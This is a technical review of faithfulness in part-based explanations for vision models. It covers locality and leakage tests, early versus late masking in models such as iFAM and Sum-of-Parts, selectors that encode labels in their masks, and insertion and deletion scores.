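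Part-prototype networks make a different kind of claim, namely that a region looks like a typical example from the training images. The original one is ProtoPNet. As Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, describe it, the network learns several prototypes for each class and compares each of them with every location in the feature map. If d is the distance from a prototype to a location's vector and η is a tiny constant, their similarity is

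similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + η))

The similarity is about 2.4 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.7 at a distance of 1. The network keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype. To score a class, it adds up these similarities, with a weight of 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes. The explanation shows a box around the area of highest similarity, next to the prototype. Each prototype's similarity comes from the single best-matching vector, not an average over a region, but that vector also comes from a late layer.

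In pathology, a scan of a tissue slide is far too large for an ordinary network, so software usually cuts it into tiles and a network encodes each tile independently. An attention module gives every tile a weight, and a classifier scores the weighted average. A tile's vector can't contain anything from another tile, as long as the tiles don't overlap and no layer mixes their vectors before pooling. A tile's weight is still not the same as its contribution to the score, since a tile with a high weight may be strong evidence that the tissue is healthy. The weight also doesn't show which cells inside the tile mattered.

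### The locality assumption

Except in the tile models, these explanations assume that the vector at a part's position mainly describes that part. This is often called the locality assumption. If it is wrong, a large contribution from the "head" vector could come from the wings. In the earlier experiment with the disconnected strip, maps highlighted pixels that had no influence. Here the main worry is that pixels outside the highlighted region may have had a lot of influence.

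Sacha and colleagues tested this for part-prototype networks with convolutional backbones. For each bird photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew its box. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, within a fixed limit, using a gradient-based algorithm to lower the prototype's similarity as much as possible. If the similarity depended only on the pixels in the box, it would not change.

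With ProtoPNet, the highest similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. With TesNet, a later model with a different similarity function, similarity fell by only 3.4%, although accuracy still dropped from 81.6% to 75.8%. The fall in similarity is better evidence than the loss of accuracy. The pixels outside one prototype's box may lie inside the boxes of others, so accuracy can drop even if no box is misleading.

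This kind of attack approximates the worst case. It shows that pixels outside the region can change the score, but ordinary surroundings may matter much less than pixels chosen to lower it. Training can also reduce this dependence. When Sacha and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on images with random rectangles covered, the fall in similarity shrank to 5.0%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose slightly, to 78.6%.

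### Probing part vectors for the wrong part

Vision transformers are a greater concern because attention mixes their tokens from the first layer onwards. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about one part of an object ends up in the vectors of its other parts. Metonymy is referring to a thing by the name of something associated with it, as when "the crown" means a monarch. The concern is that the vector for a bird's head may similarly represent the whole bird.

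Nine pretrained backbones were tested with linear probes. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained to predict something from a network's features while the network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the features contain that information in an easily accessible form.

PDiscoFormer supplied the part masks. A separate probe was trained on each part's vector to predict the attributes of every part, so the head's probe also had to predict wing colour and tail shape. CUB has 248 attributes that each belong to one of seven body regions. CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrity faces, has 32 that each belong to one of eight regions, such as "wearing hat" or "pointy nose".

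Their measure is called part specificity. For a body region g, it is

PS_g = (average precision score of the parts that match g) − (average precision score of the other parts)

Mean average precision is high when a probe ranks images that have an attribute above those that don't, and a perfect score is 1. Suppose the wing's vector predicts wing attributes with a score of 0.50, and the other parts' vectors score 0.48 on average. The wing's specificity is the difference, 0.02, so the probe predicts wing attributes almost as well from the other parts as from the wing. The final score is the average specificity over all regions.

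They computed the part vectors in two ways. Late masking ran the whole image through the backbone, then averaged the patch tokens inside each mask. Early masking gave each part its own copy of the tokens that summarise an image and blocked attention between parts in every layer, so each part's vector depended only on its own patches.

| Backbone | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
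|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

The last two backbones have no summary token, so the early-masking test is hard to apply to them. The last four all come from work that tried to make features more local, but that helped strikingly little. SAM did best on faces with late masking, at 0.094, still far below what the other backbones reached on isolated parts.

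Low specificity can come from real correlations between parts as well as from leakage. A bird with a black head often has black wings, so a probe could predict the wings from a vector that described only the head. Early masking is therefore the reference. It uses the same images, attributes and masks, so the real correlations remain, but attention can no longer carry information between parts. With DINOv3 on CUB, early masking raised specificity from 0.019 to 0.070. The correlations limit specificity to about that level even for isolated parts, and leakage plausibly accounts for most of the gap between the two scores.

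The two datasets differ as expected. Wearing a hat is only weakly related to having a pointy nose, and isolated face parts reached about 0.26. On whole faces, the same backbones mostly scored between 0.02 and 0.06, so the part vectors lost nearly all their specificity.

Aniraj and colleagues describe the difference as about threefold on CUB and tenfold on CelebA. The CUB figure is generous, because the seven ratios average 2.2 and only DINOv3's exceeds three. The ratio for MAE is just 1.2. On CelebA the average is about 8.5. Still, the difference is in the same direction in all 14 comparisons, which is strong evidence that the effect is real.

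One weakness of the comparison is that late masking averages patch tokens, whereas early masking appears to read the summary token, so the two conditions differ in more than leakage. Running the early-masking test with averaged patch tokens would separate the two changes and allow SelfPatch and SAM to be included. The backbones also learned from whole images, so a lone wing is an unusual input for them. This could lower the scores of the matching parts, in which case the true ceiling is higher than the one in the table. Finally, the masks come from a model that has processed the whole image, and the outline of a part can reveal something about its neighbours, just as a hole in the shape of sunglasses reveals the sunglasses.

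### Chest X-rays

Part specificity needs attributes that always belong to the same part. In chest X-rays, a finding such as fluid or a lesion can appear in different places, so Aniraj and colleagues used a second measure, the most predictive part overlap. For each finding, they looked for the part whose probe gave the highest output, and checked whether this part touched the area that radiologists had outlined:

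overlap = (images with the finding where the top part touches the outlined area) / (all images with the finding)

The X-rays come from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images. Outlines exist only for images in its validation and test sets, which have 234 and 668 images. With RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, the average over ten findings rose from 0.53 with late masking to 0.62 with early masking. The average rose from 0.49 to 0.57 with DINOv3 and from 0.52 to 0.56 with DINOv2.

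| Finding (RAD-DINO) | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Lung opacity | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Lung lesion | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Edema | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Consolidation | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Atelectasis | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Support devices | 0.77 | 0.89 |

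More than half of the gain comes from pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Without it, the averages would be 0.54 and 0.59. The pneumothorax values for all three backbones are multiples of 0.1, which suggests that only about ten images had this finding and that the jump from 0.40 to 0.90 reflects five of them. The values for lung lesion, where late masking did better, are all either 0.36 or 0.43 across the three backbones. This would fit 14 images, in which case the difference is one image.

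The overlap measure is also lenient because it counts any shared area, however small, so a large part can overlap a large finding by chance. The cardiomediastinum (the heart and the rest of the middle of the chest) takes up a large area, which may be why its enlargement scores about 0.8 with either kind of masking. Comparing these scores with those of randomly chosen parts would show how much of each is due to chance. The measure also assumes that outputs from different parts' probes are on the same scale, because it uses the highest output.

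These problems affect the absolute values more than the difference between late and early masking, since both use the same parts and outlines. RAD-DINO improved on nine of ten findings, so leakage probably plays a role. But even with early masking, the most predictive part missed the outlined area in 38% of cases, averaged over findings, and leakage through attention can't explain those misses. Some may come from real associations within the X-ray, for example if a chest drain in one part predicts a collapsed lung in another.

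Aniraj and colleagues take the low overlap with late masking as a sign that predictions frequently come from outside the diseased area. That would be a serious fault in a hospital's diagnostic model, but the test examined only probes on fixed features. It gives a reason to check a working diagnostic model but can't replace that check.

### Does "uninterpretable" follow?

The abstract of the 2026 study concludes that leakage compromises the faithfulness of these methods, "ultimately rendering them uninterpretable". One objection is that a probe shows what information a vector contains, but a classifier may not use all of it. A head vector could contain the colour of the wings while the species classifier relied on the beak. Calling the methods uninterpretable would require evidence from complete models that the classifier uses the leaked information.

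In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) took trained part-based models and encoded each part alone, deleting the tokens of all the other parts. On CUB, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 55.9% for PDiscoFormer and from 82.9% to 42.6% for a version of ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone. These models evidently used information from outside their parts, although some of the loss must come from the unfamiliar input.

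They then retrained the last layers of each backbone and its classifier on isolated parts. PDiscoFormer recovered to 85.1%, whereas ProtoPNet reached only 54.3%. So PDiscoFormer's parts contain nearly enough evidence for the task, even if the original model didn't rely on them alone. The 85.1% somewhat overstates the recovery, because the original PDiscoFormer keeps almost all of its backbone fixed and the retrained one doesn't. On photographs of aircraft, the retrained version with isolated parts even beat the original by 84.7% to 50.6%, and isolating the parts can hardly explain that gain.

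A second test used pixels. Tomczyk and colleagues painted over one part with the average colour and measured how much evidence the model still credited to that part. If e_n(x) is the evidence for part n in image x, and x₋ₙ is the image with part n painted over, the retained share is

retained = Σ_n |e_n(x₋ₙ)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|

With the average colour as the fill, PDiscoFormer retained 66% of the evidence and ProtoPNet 84%. The paper's own model retained 6%, which must come from the painted area because the model encodes parts separately. The formula ignores signs, so evidence that switched from supporting a class to opposing it would still count as retained. The result also depends on the fill. With blur, PDiscoFormer retained 108% and the paper's own model 19%. But the gap between 66% and 6% with the average colour is too large for the fill to explain.

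The test most relevant to the word "uninterpretable" is whether the contributions a model reports for its parts predict what happens when someone removes those parts. On 200 bird photographs, the rank correlation between reported contributions and the effects of removal was 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and 0.17 for ProtoPNet, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are poor results for models promoted mainly for their explanations. Tomczyk and colleagues report 0.94 for their own model, so they have an interest in the comparison, and an independent replication would be useful.

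Leakage only partly explains these low correlations. Sum-of-Parts, You and colleagues' model, which runs a network separately on each group of patches, leaked very little in the same tests, yet its correlation was only 0.04. Its groups differ from image to image and may show some of the same content, so removing one might change little when another carries the same evidence. Isolating the parts shows where a contribution comes from, but doesn't ensure that the contribution predicts the effect of removing that part.

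"Interpretable" can also mean that people can predict the model's output. Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 33 participants guessed a model's output from its explanation. They were right in 33.3% of trials with PDiscoFormer, 38.4% with Grad-CAM and 46.5% with ProtoViT, another prototype model. Yet isolation had reduced ProtoViT's accuracy from 82.5% to 0.7%, a far larger drop than PDiscoFormer's. With so few participants the order could easily change, but these results give no sign that a leaky model is always harder to predict.

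Calling late-masking models "uninterpretable" therefore seems too strong. Such a model still shows exactly which vectors it pooled and what each contributed to the output, and the ranking of its parts is somewhat related to the effect of removing them. The evidence does undermine the step from vectors to pixels, which is why most people want a part-based explanation. The probes and the isolation tests both show that readers need separate evidence to conclude that PDiscoFormer recognised a bird's head, even when the head is the part listed as contributing most.

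Early masking prevents this leakage, and Aniraj and colleagues use it in a two-stage version of their model. In an existing model, an analyst can check one part at a time by filling in everything outside it and recomputing the part's class score. If the score for the gull's head stays about the same after the wings and the sea are filled in, the head's pixels are probably enough to produce it. If the score drops sharply, either the evidence came from outside the head or the model reacted to the fill. Repeating the test with a different fill can help to tell which.

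## Models whose prediction sees only the selected regions

With early masking, a selector processes the whole image and outputs a mask, and a predictor receives only the regions the mask keeps. If the mask keeps a gull and drops the sea, the predictor's features cannot contain the sea's colour or texture. But the selector has processed the sea, so the mask may still depend on it.

### Blocking attention to dropped patches

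A transformer updates each token by taking a weighted average over all the tokens. iFAM, the two-stage model that Aniraj and colleagues built on PDiscoFormer, changes these weights in every layer of the predictor:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M) V

M_ij = −∞ if s_i = 0 or s_j = 0, and M_ij = 0 otherwise

The matrices Q, K and V come from the tokens, D is the length of their vectors, and s_i is 1 if the mask keeps patch i and 0 if not. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. A dropped patch has a score of minus infinity, and e to that power is zero, so the patch gets a weight of exactly zero.

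Suppose a token on the gull has attention scores of 2 and 1 for two gull patches and 3 for a sea patch. Ordinary attention gives them weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so most of the update comes from the sea. If a mask excludes the sea patch, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Late masking would discard the sea's own vector after the last layer, but by then the gull's tokens would already contain information about the sea.

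Blocking attention to the dropped tokens in every layer has the same effect as deleting them before the first layer, so a trained model can delete them to save computation. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that iFAM needs 22.8 billion operations per image if the mask keeps 30% of the patches, compared with 17.5 billion for a single ordinary transformer.

### Training a selector through a hard mask

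iFAM uses a PDiscoFormer as its selector, but assigns each patch entirely to one part or to the background. It then merges the object parts into a single mask for the predictor.

All-or-nothing masks are awkward to train with gradients. If a patch's share for "object" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the hard mask stays the same, so the gradient is zero and the predictor's errors can't improve the selector. The straight-through trick gets around this by combining a hard and a soft mask:

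mask = stop(hard) + soft − stop(soft)

Here stop(·) makes the training software treat a value as a constant. The two soft terms cancel, so the predictor receives the hard mask, but the gradient is that of the soft mask. This gradient is only an approximation, because the predictor never used the soft mask. Computing it also requires the second stage to process the whole image during training, so deleting tokens saves computation only after training.

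### Misleading backgrounds

A fair comparison of early and late masking should use equally good masks, so Aniraj and colleagues include models that apply reference outlines of the birds either early or late. They report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They also train models on CUB and test them on Waterbird200, which puts the same birds on misleading backgrounds.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | CUB | Waterbird200 |
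|---|---|---|---|
| Reference outlines, early | 97.2 | 91.4 | 88.8 |
| Reference outlines, late | 84.0 | 90.7 | 74.8 |
| iFAM, learned masks | 97.0 | 90.4 | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, no mask | 95.8 | 91.6 | 68.4 |

Early masking improved accuracy by 13 to 14 points where the background was misleading and by less than one point on ordinary CUB photographs. This is strong evidence that late-masked features contain background information and that the classifier uses it, even when the mask outlines the object accurately.

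iFAM nearly matched the reference outlines without needing any outlines for training. On Waterbirds, though, a fine-tuned DINOv2 with no mask was only 1.2 points behind, so most of iFAM's lead over older methods there probably comes from its pretrained backbone. Waterbird200 is a better test of the masking, and the gap there was almost 18 points. PDiscoFormer, which uses late masking, reached at most 76.8% on it.

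ImageNet-9 measures how much accuracy drops when objects are pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds typical of their class. iFAM's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.1%, while that of an ordinary DINOv2 of the same size fell from 93.1% to 87.1%. iFAM used a single foreground region because the classes have no anatomy in common.

Aniraj and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the model one at a time. They tested these versions on Waterbird200 and on MetaShift, a cat-and-dog dataset. MetaShift's training photographs mostly show dogs outdoors and cats indoors, but its test photographs are all indoors.

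| Version, with four parts unless stated | Waterbird200 | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| Soft masks | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Predictor's backbone frozen | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| Selector without its own classification loss | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| One region, no penalties on its shape | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| No second stage | 76.0 | 75.5 |

Moving the mask to the input accounts for most of the improvement. Making the mask hard adds 0.4 points on one dataset and 2.3 on the other. A hard mask is still useful for the explanation, because without it the dropped patches may have influenced the prediction.

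The selector also matters a great deal. A version with one region and no shape penalties loses 6 to 10 points, even though its predictor is just as isolated from the dropped patches. Because this version changes both the number of parts and the penalties, the table doesn't show which caused the loss. The number of parts can have a large effect, since worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 88.6% with four parts and 78.8% with eight.

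### Removing a part at test time

When the model used eight parts on MetaShift, one consistently covered indoor furnishings. An analyst can drop such a part from the predictor's input without retraining. All classes share the same parts, so the analyst only has to decide once for the whole dataset. Dropping the furnishings part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%.

The same paper tests part removal on SIIM-ACR, a set of chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube. The scores below are AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

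| Model | MetaShift, worst-group accuracy | X-rays, worst-group AUC | X-rays, average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 75.5 | 48.1 | 92.6 |
| PDiscoFormer, part removed | 76.8 | 48.1 | 92.6 |
| iFAM | 78.8 | 65.9 | 92.1 |
| iFAM, part removed | 81.7 | 67.3 | 90.6 |
| iFAM, part and outlying patches removed | 83.0 | 69.0 | 91.1 |

PDiscoFormer has an average AUC of 92.6% but fails completely on the hardest group. iFAM does much better there, but still scores below the 72.0% that the same paper reports for ground-truth boxes around the disease. A network trained with outlines of the disease reached 82.0%.

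For the X-rays, the removed part covered the centre of the chest, where a pneumothorax seldom appears but tubes often do. Removing it had no effect on PDiscoFormer's worst-group score, probably because the vectors of the other parts still contained information about the tubes. In iFAM, removing a part removes its pixels from the predictor's input, so part removal is a useful test of what the model relies on. The improvement came with a 1.5-point drop in average AUC.

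An analyst can find the harmful part by looking at the maps, or by removing each part in turn and comparing accuracy on validation images. The second approach works only if the misleading link doesn't hold in the validation images. If all the cats in those images are indoors too, removing the furnishings will probably lower accuracy, and the analyst will keep the harmful part.

The variant in the last row of the table also removes patches that look unlike the rest of their part. It treats a patch as background if it is farther from the part's prototype than 99% of the part's training patches. On Waterbird200, with eight parts, this raised the selected area's overlap with the true bird outline from 68.6% to 72.4%. Aniraj and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but a stricter 97% limit lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 0.4 points.

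### Encoding each part separately

A single mask for the whole bird keeps out the background, but the head's tokens can still exchange information with the wing's. The model in the May 2026 study of leakage prevents this as well. Aniraj and colleagues block attention between its parts, as in their early-masking test. The model predicts attributes, such as wing colour or a finding on an X-ray. If S_ck is the score for attribute c from part k, the final score is

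ŷ_c = Σ_k W_ck S_ck, where W_ck = exp(S_ck) / Σ_j exp(S_cj)

If the wing's score for "blue wing" is 2 and the head's is 0, the wing gets 88% of the weight and the final score is 1.76. This encourages the selector to find a part that contains good evidence for each attribute.

They trained a one-stage version with late masking and three two-stage versions with different masks. The table gives the overlap measure for chest X-rays, part specificity for birds and faces, and how well the discovered bird parts match labelled body regions (0 is chance and 100 is perfect).

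| Version | X-ray overlap | Specificity, birds | Specificity, faces | Match with bird parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 50.27 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 0.56 | 0.052 | 0.163 | 71.01 |
| Two stages, straight-through | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 73.93 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 0.28 | 0.046 | 0.167 | 41.95 |

Plain hard masks isolate the parts as strictly as straight-through masks, but they left X-ray overlap slightly below the one-stage model's, so isolation alone didn't produce the gain on X-rays. Straight-through masks also pass feedback from the predictor to the selector. In a leaky model, a mask over a small corner of the lung can be enough for the prediction, because the features there also describe the rest of the lung. Once the parts are isolated, a mask that misses half the evidence lowers accuracy, and the feedback trains the selector to widen it.

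The score of 0.76 is hard to interpret because the straight-through version produced the largest masks and the overlap measure favours large parts. The gain may come from mask size rather than better location of disease. Reporting how much of each chosen part lies inside the radiologists' outline would help separate the two explanations. The results for birds are more reassuring, because isolation with hard masks already accounts for most of the improvement and the match with labelled parts doesn't automatically rise with mask size.

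The table doesn't support Aniraj and colleagues' claim that the 0.28 for soft masks proves that even a little gradient flow across part boundaries makes the model exploit leakage. The straight-through version also uses the soft masks' gradients, and it had the best overlap. The soft version matched it on specificity for faces, so something else may have gone wrong on the X-rays. They report that the two-stage design needs roughly twice as much computation as one stage.

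### Sum-of-Parts

Sum-of-Parts, which You and colleagues designed to work with almost any backbone, makes a prediction in five steps:

1. A group generator processes the whole image and produces up to 20 attention maps over the patches.
2. Each map becomes a group g_i by keeping the highest-scoring 20% of patches, or about 39 out of 196. The other patches turn black.
3. The backbone h, which stays frozen, runs once on each masked image.
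4. A second attention module gives each group a weight c_i, and many of the weights are exactly zero.
5. The output is the weighted sum f(x) = Σ_i c_i h(g_i ⊙ x), where ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the image.

The zeros in step 4 come from sparsemax, an alternative to softmax. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The zero weights leave a reader with fewer groups to examine.

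During training, this model multiplies each group's output by a factor instead of using the straight-through trick. The factor is the attention on the selected patches minus the attention on the rest. If the selected patches hold 70% of the attention, the factor is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When a group's output helps the prediction, training can raise this factor by moving more attention to the selected patches.

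The group contributions in Sum-of-Parts add up exactly to the output, but the model is much less accurate than its unmodified backbone. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, its error rate was 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the backbone. The best of the other methods compared, which kept the 20% of patches ranked highest by SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), had an error rate of 30.6%. That comparison somewhat favours Sum-of-Parts, because its five groups of 20% can together cover the whole image, while the SHAP version has only one group.

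Twenty groups require 20 runs of the backbone per image. Performance levelled off at five groups, which would cut the computation to about a quarter, but using only two raised the error rate by another 6 points. Part of the remaining error may come from the black patches, which stay in the input and which the frozen backbone was never trained to handle. You et al. cite evidence that transformers perform well with missing patches, but the results on medical scans described earlier suggest that this isn't always true.

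You et al. also trained the model on maps of matter in the universe to estimate two cosmological quantities. Groups covering voids, which are regions with little matter, had an average weight of 50.7% for one quantity and 41.5% for the other. These percentages are only weights, although the researchers call them contributions.

### What the theorems say about groups

You and colleagues justify the use of groups with theorems about insertion and deletion errors. Let f* be the function to explain and α_i the contribution of group G_i. For a set of features S,

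insertion error = |f*(only S present) − f*(nothing present) − Σ α_i over groups entirely inside S|

deletion error = |f*(everything present) − f*(S removed) − Σ α_i over groups that share a feature with S|

Separate contributions for single features can't describe the waterbird model that needs both the gull and the water. Removing the gull, the water or both lowers the score by the same 0.8. Contributions a for the gull and b for the water would have to satisfy a = 0.8, b = 0.8 and a + b = 0.8, which is impossible. Whatever values a and b take, the errors in predicting the three drops add up to at least 0.8. A single group containing both regions, with a contribution of 0.8, matches all three drops.

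The first theorem generalises this to a product of d yes-or-no features and gives a lower bound on the total deletion error of any explanation that scores each feature separately. The second gives a similar bound on insertion error for the sum of two products that share some features. The third, however, shows that for any polynomial with m terms, m groups are enough to make both errors zero for every set S.

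You et al. also conjecture that the total error of single-feature explanations, summed over all possible sets S, grows exponentially with the number of features. They base this on curves fitted to results for up to 20 features. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so the total can grow quickly even if the typical error doesn't. For a product of 20 features, their curve gives a total of about 185,000 over roughly a million sets, or 0.18 per set. The average for two features is 0.25. The theorems show that single-feature scores can't be exact, but they don't show that the scores get worse on average as images get larger.

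Sum-of-Parts also can't always achieve what the positive theorem shows is possible. For the model that needs either the gull or the water, three groups give zero error if the gull contributes 0.8, the water contributes 0.8, and the two together contribute −0.8. Sum-of-Parts can't produce the third contribution, because its weights are never negative and the backbone's output for the gull and water together is positive. Its groups are also limited to 20% of the patches, so if the gull and the water the model needs cover a third of the picture, no single group can hold them both. The theorem also establishes only that suitable groups exist, not that training will find them.

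### A label hidden in the mask

Early masking guarantees that dropped pixels don't reach the predictor directly, but they can still influence the prediction through the selector. Suppose the selector recognises a waterbird by the sea in the background and keeps one patch in the left corner, but keeps one in the right corner for a landbird. The predictor can learn to tell the classes apart from the position of the patch, and the map will highlight a meaningless piece of sky. Choosing two patches from a 14×14 grid gives 19,110 possible masks, more than enough for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to have its own.

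Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, showed in a simple experiment that a region selector can reveal the label through which regions it keeps. Their training objective rewards masks that keep as little information about the image as possible while still allowing a classifier to predict the label. They used images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and added four solid rectangles, called anchors, which were the same whatever the digit. The trained selector often kept some of the anchors and none of the digit. The classifier was still about 99% accurate, because the choice of anchors revealed the digit.

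They then revealed additional rectangles of the image at random, and accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. If the classifier had relied on the digit, seeing more of the image should have done little harm. Even after they retrained the classifier on these altered masks, accuracy for the worst digit was only 70.3%.

Randomising the masks from the start of training largely solved the problem. A code based on anchors is unreliable when extra areas may appear, so the selector learned to keep pixels from the digits. Accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit, even with randomised masks.

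The same thing happened with real photographs of house numbers, where the task was to count the digits. Some selectors hid the digits and kept the area around them. The total size of the mask alone predicted the count with 59% accuracy, 3 points below the classifier that received the masked image. Randomisation again moved the masks to the digits in nearly all cases.

Zhmoginov and colleagues also tried an objective that rewards only the label information that the visible pixels add to what the mask already reveals. It worked on the digits with anchors, giving 94% accuracy and masks nearly independent of the label. But when the task was to detect a rectangle added to images, the selector learned to encode the answer in the proportion of pixels it kept in the centre. Their simplest precaution is to limit how much of the image each part of the selector can process, but a selector may need to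 process a larger area to find the object.

iFAM's shape penalties and shared parts make an arbitrary code harder to learn, but they don't rule one out. Its accuracy on Waterbird200 is evidence against a code based on the background, since such a code should fail when the background changes. A code based on the bird itself would pass that test.

You et al. checked their masks more directly by training a separate network to predict the label from the masks alone. With Sum-of-Parts masks, the network was right 0.10% of the time, which is chance for 1,000 classes. With masks from two post hoc methods, FullGrad and AGI, it was right 13.40% and 10.66% of the time. Neither method was trained to encode labels in its masks, so the masks probably reveal the class through the object's outline. A score above chance therefore doesn't prove that a selector has learned to encode the label.

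The result for Sum-of-Parts looks suspiciously good. Its groups overlapped the true object outlines more than FullGrad's did (0.63 against 0.51), so they should reveal at least as much about the object's shape. The probe may have failed to learn from these masks. A better reason to trust Sum-of-Parts is that its backbone stays frozen, so it can't learn a shared code with the selector, as a predictor trained alongside the selector could.

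### Replacing the dropped area with noise

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, use early masking with a convolutional network and fill the dropped area with noise. Their selector outputs a mask M, and the classifier, a ResNet-18, receives

x_masked = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ noise

The noise has the same mean and spread as the image, which avoids the sudden contrast of a black fill. One penalty pushes most mask values towards 0 or 1, and another keeps the mask smooth, so the mask is almost binary with soft edges. The same classifier also trains on the unmasked image, and a further penalty pushes its features for the two versions closer together.

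On ImageNet, accuracy was 68.0% with masked images and 69.8% with unmasked ones, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The gap in accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, a set of very small images, where the masked version reached 67.0% and the ordinary network 75.5%. After Formby and colleagues pasted the ImageNet objects onto new backgrounds, the masked version scored 60.0% and the ordinary network 57.2%. They also claim better results on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unusually difficult photographs, but the scores were 2.09% and 1.98%, a difference of about eight images.

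The masks kept about half of the image on average, so these small losses are less surprising than they would be for masks that closely outlined the object. On abdominal ultrasound scans, the selector could meet its target for how much of the image to hide mostly by masking the black border, and it often kept the whole centre of the scan.

Formby and colleagues claim only that the visible regions are sufficient for the masked prediction, and they warn against reading the mask as a full account of the model's decision. The model also makes an unmasked prediction, which a user can compare with the masked one. If the two disagree, something outside the visible regions affected the unmasked prediction. If they agree, the visible regions may be enough, but the hidden regions could still have contributed to the unmasked prediction.

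Even the claim of sufficiency needs qualification. Part of the original image shows through at the mask's soft edges. The noise also takes its mean and spread from the whole image, so a bright sea changes the fill even if the mask hides all of it. The selector and classifier also train together, the condition that allowed the anchor code to develop. The paper reports no test for labels encoded in the mask. A simple check would be to place each mask over pure noise with a fixed mean and spread, so that no image content remains, and measure how often the classifier still predicts the original label.

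## Measuring faithfulness by inserting and deleting regions

Most comparisons of explanation methods rely on the insertion score and the deletion score. Both depend only on how a map ranks the regions. The insertion test starts with an image that is all fill and restores the regions one at a time, highest-ranked first. The deletion test starts with the intact image and replaces the regions with fill in the same order. After each step, the analyst records the model's output for one class.

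### Two curves and their areas

Each test produces a curve, and the score is the area under it. If y₀ is the output at the start and yₙ the output after n equal steps,

area = (y₀/2 + y₁ + … + yₙ₋₁ + yₙ/2) / n

The table gives invented outputs for an image with four equal regions. All three rows use the same ranking.

| Regions restored or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
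| Insertion, black fill | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.7125 |
| Deletion, black fill | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Deletion, another fill | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

For the first row, the sum is 0.05 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.45 = 2.85, and dividing by 4 gives 0.7125. A high insertion score and a low deletion score are good because they show that adding the top-ranked regions quickly restores the output and removing them quickly reduces it. With the second fill, the deletion score rises from 0.325 to 0.55, although the model, the image and the map are the same.

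Papers calculate the area in slightly different ways. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, average the outputs after each step and leave out the starting output, which would give 0.8125 and 0.225 for the first two rows. The difference disappears over thousands of small steps but is large with four regions.

The word "deletion" can also mean two different tests. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports a "pixel-deletion" test that removes the least relevant pixels first, so a high score is good. With the same fill, this is the insertion test run backwards. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the deletion curve using the same order and concludes that the insertion score equals 1 minus the deletion score. That doesn't hold for the usual deletion score. In the invented example,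 the deletion score is 0.325, which would make the insertion score 0.675, but it is 0.7125. The difference can be much larger.

### What each score rewards

The waterbird models show how the scores depend on the model as well as the map. As before, each model outputs 0.9 on the full photograph and 0.1 on a blank one. The gull and the water are two regions of equal size.

| What the model needs | Ranked first | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
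|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gull | Gull | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The gull | Water | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Either one | Gull or water | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Both together | Gull or water | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

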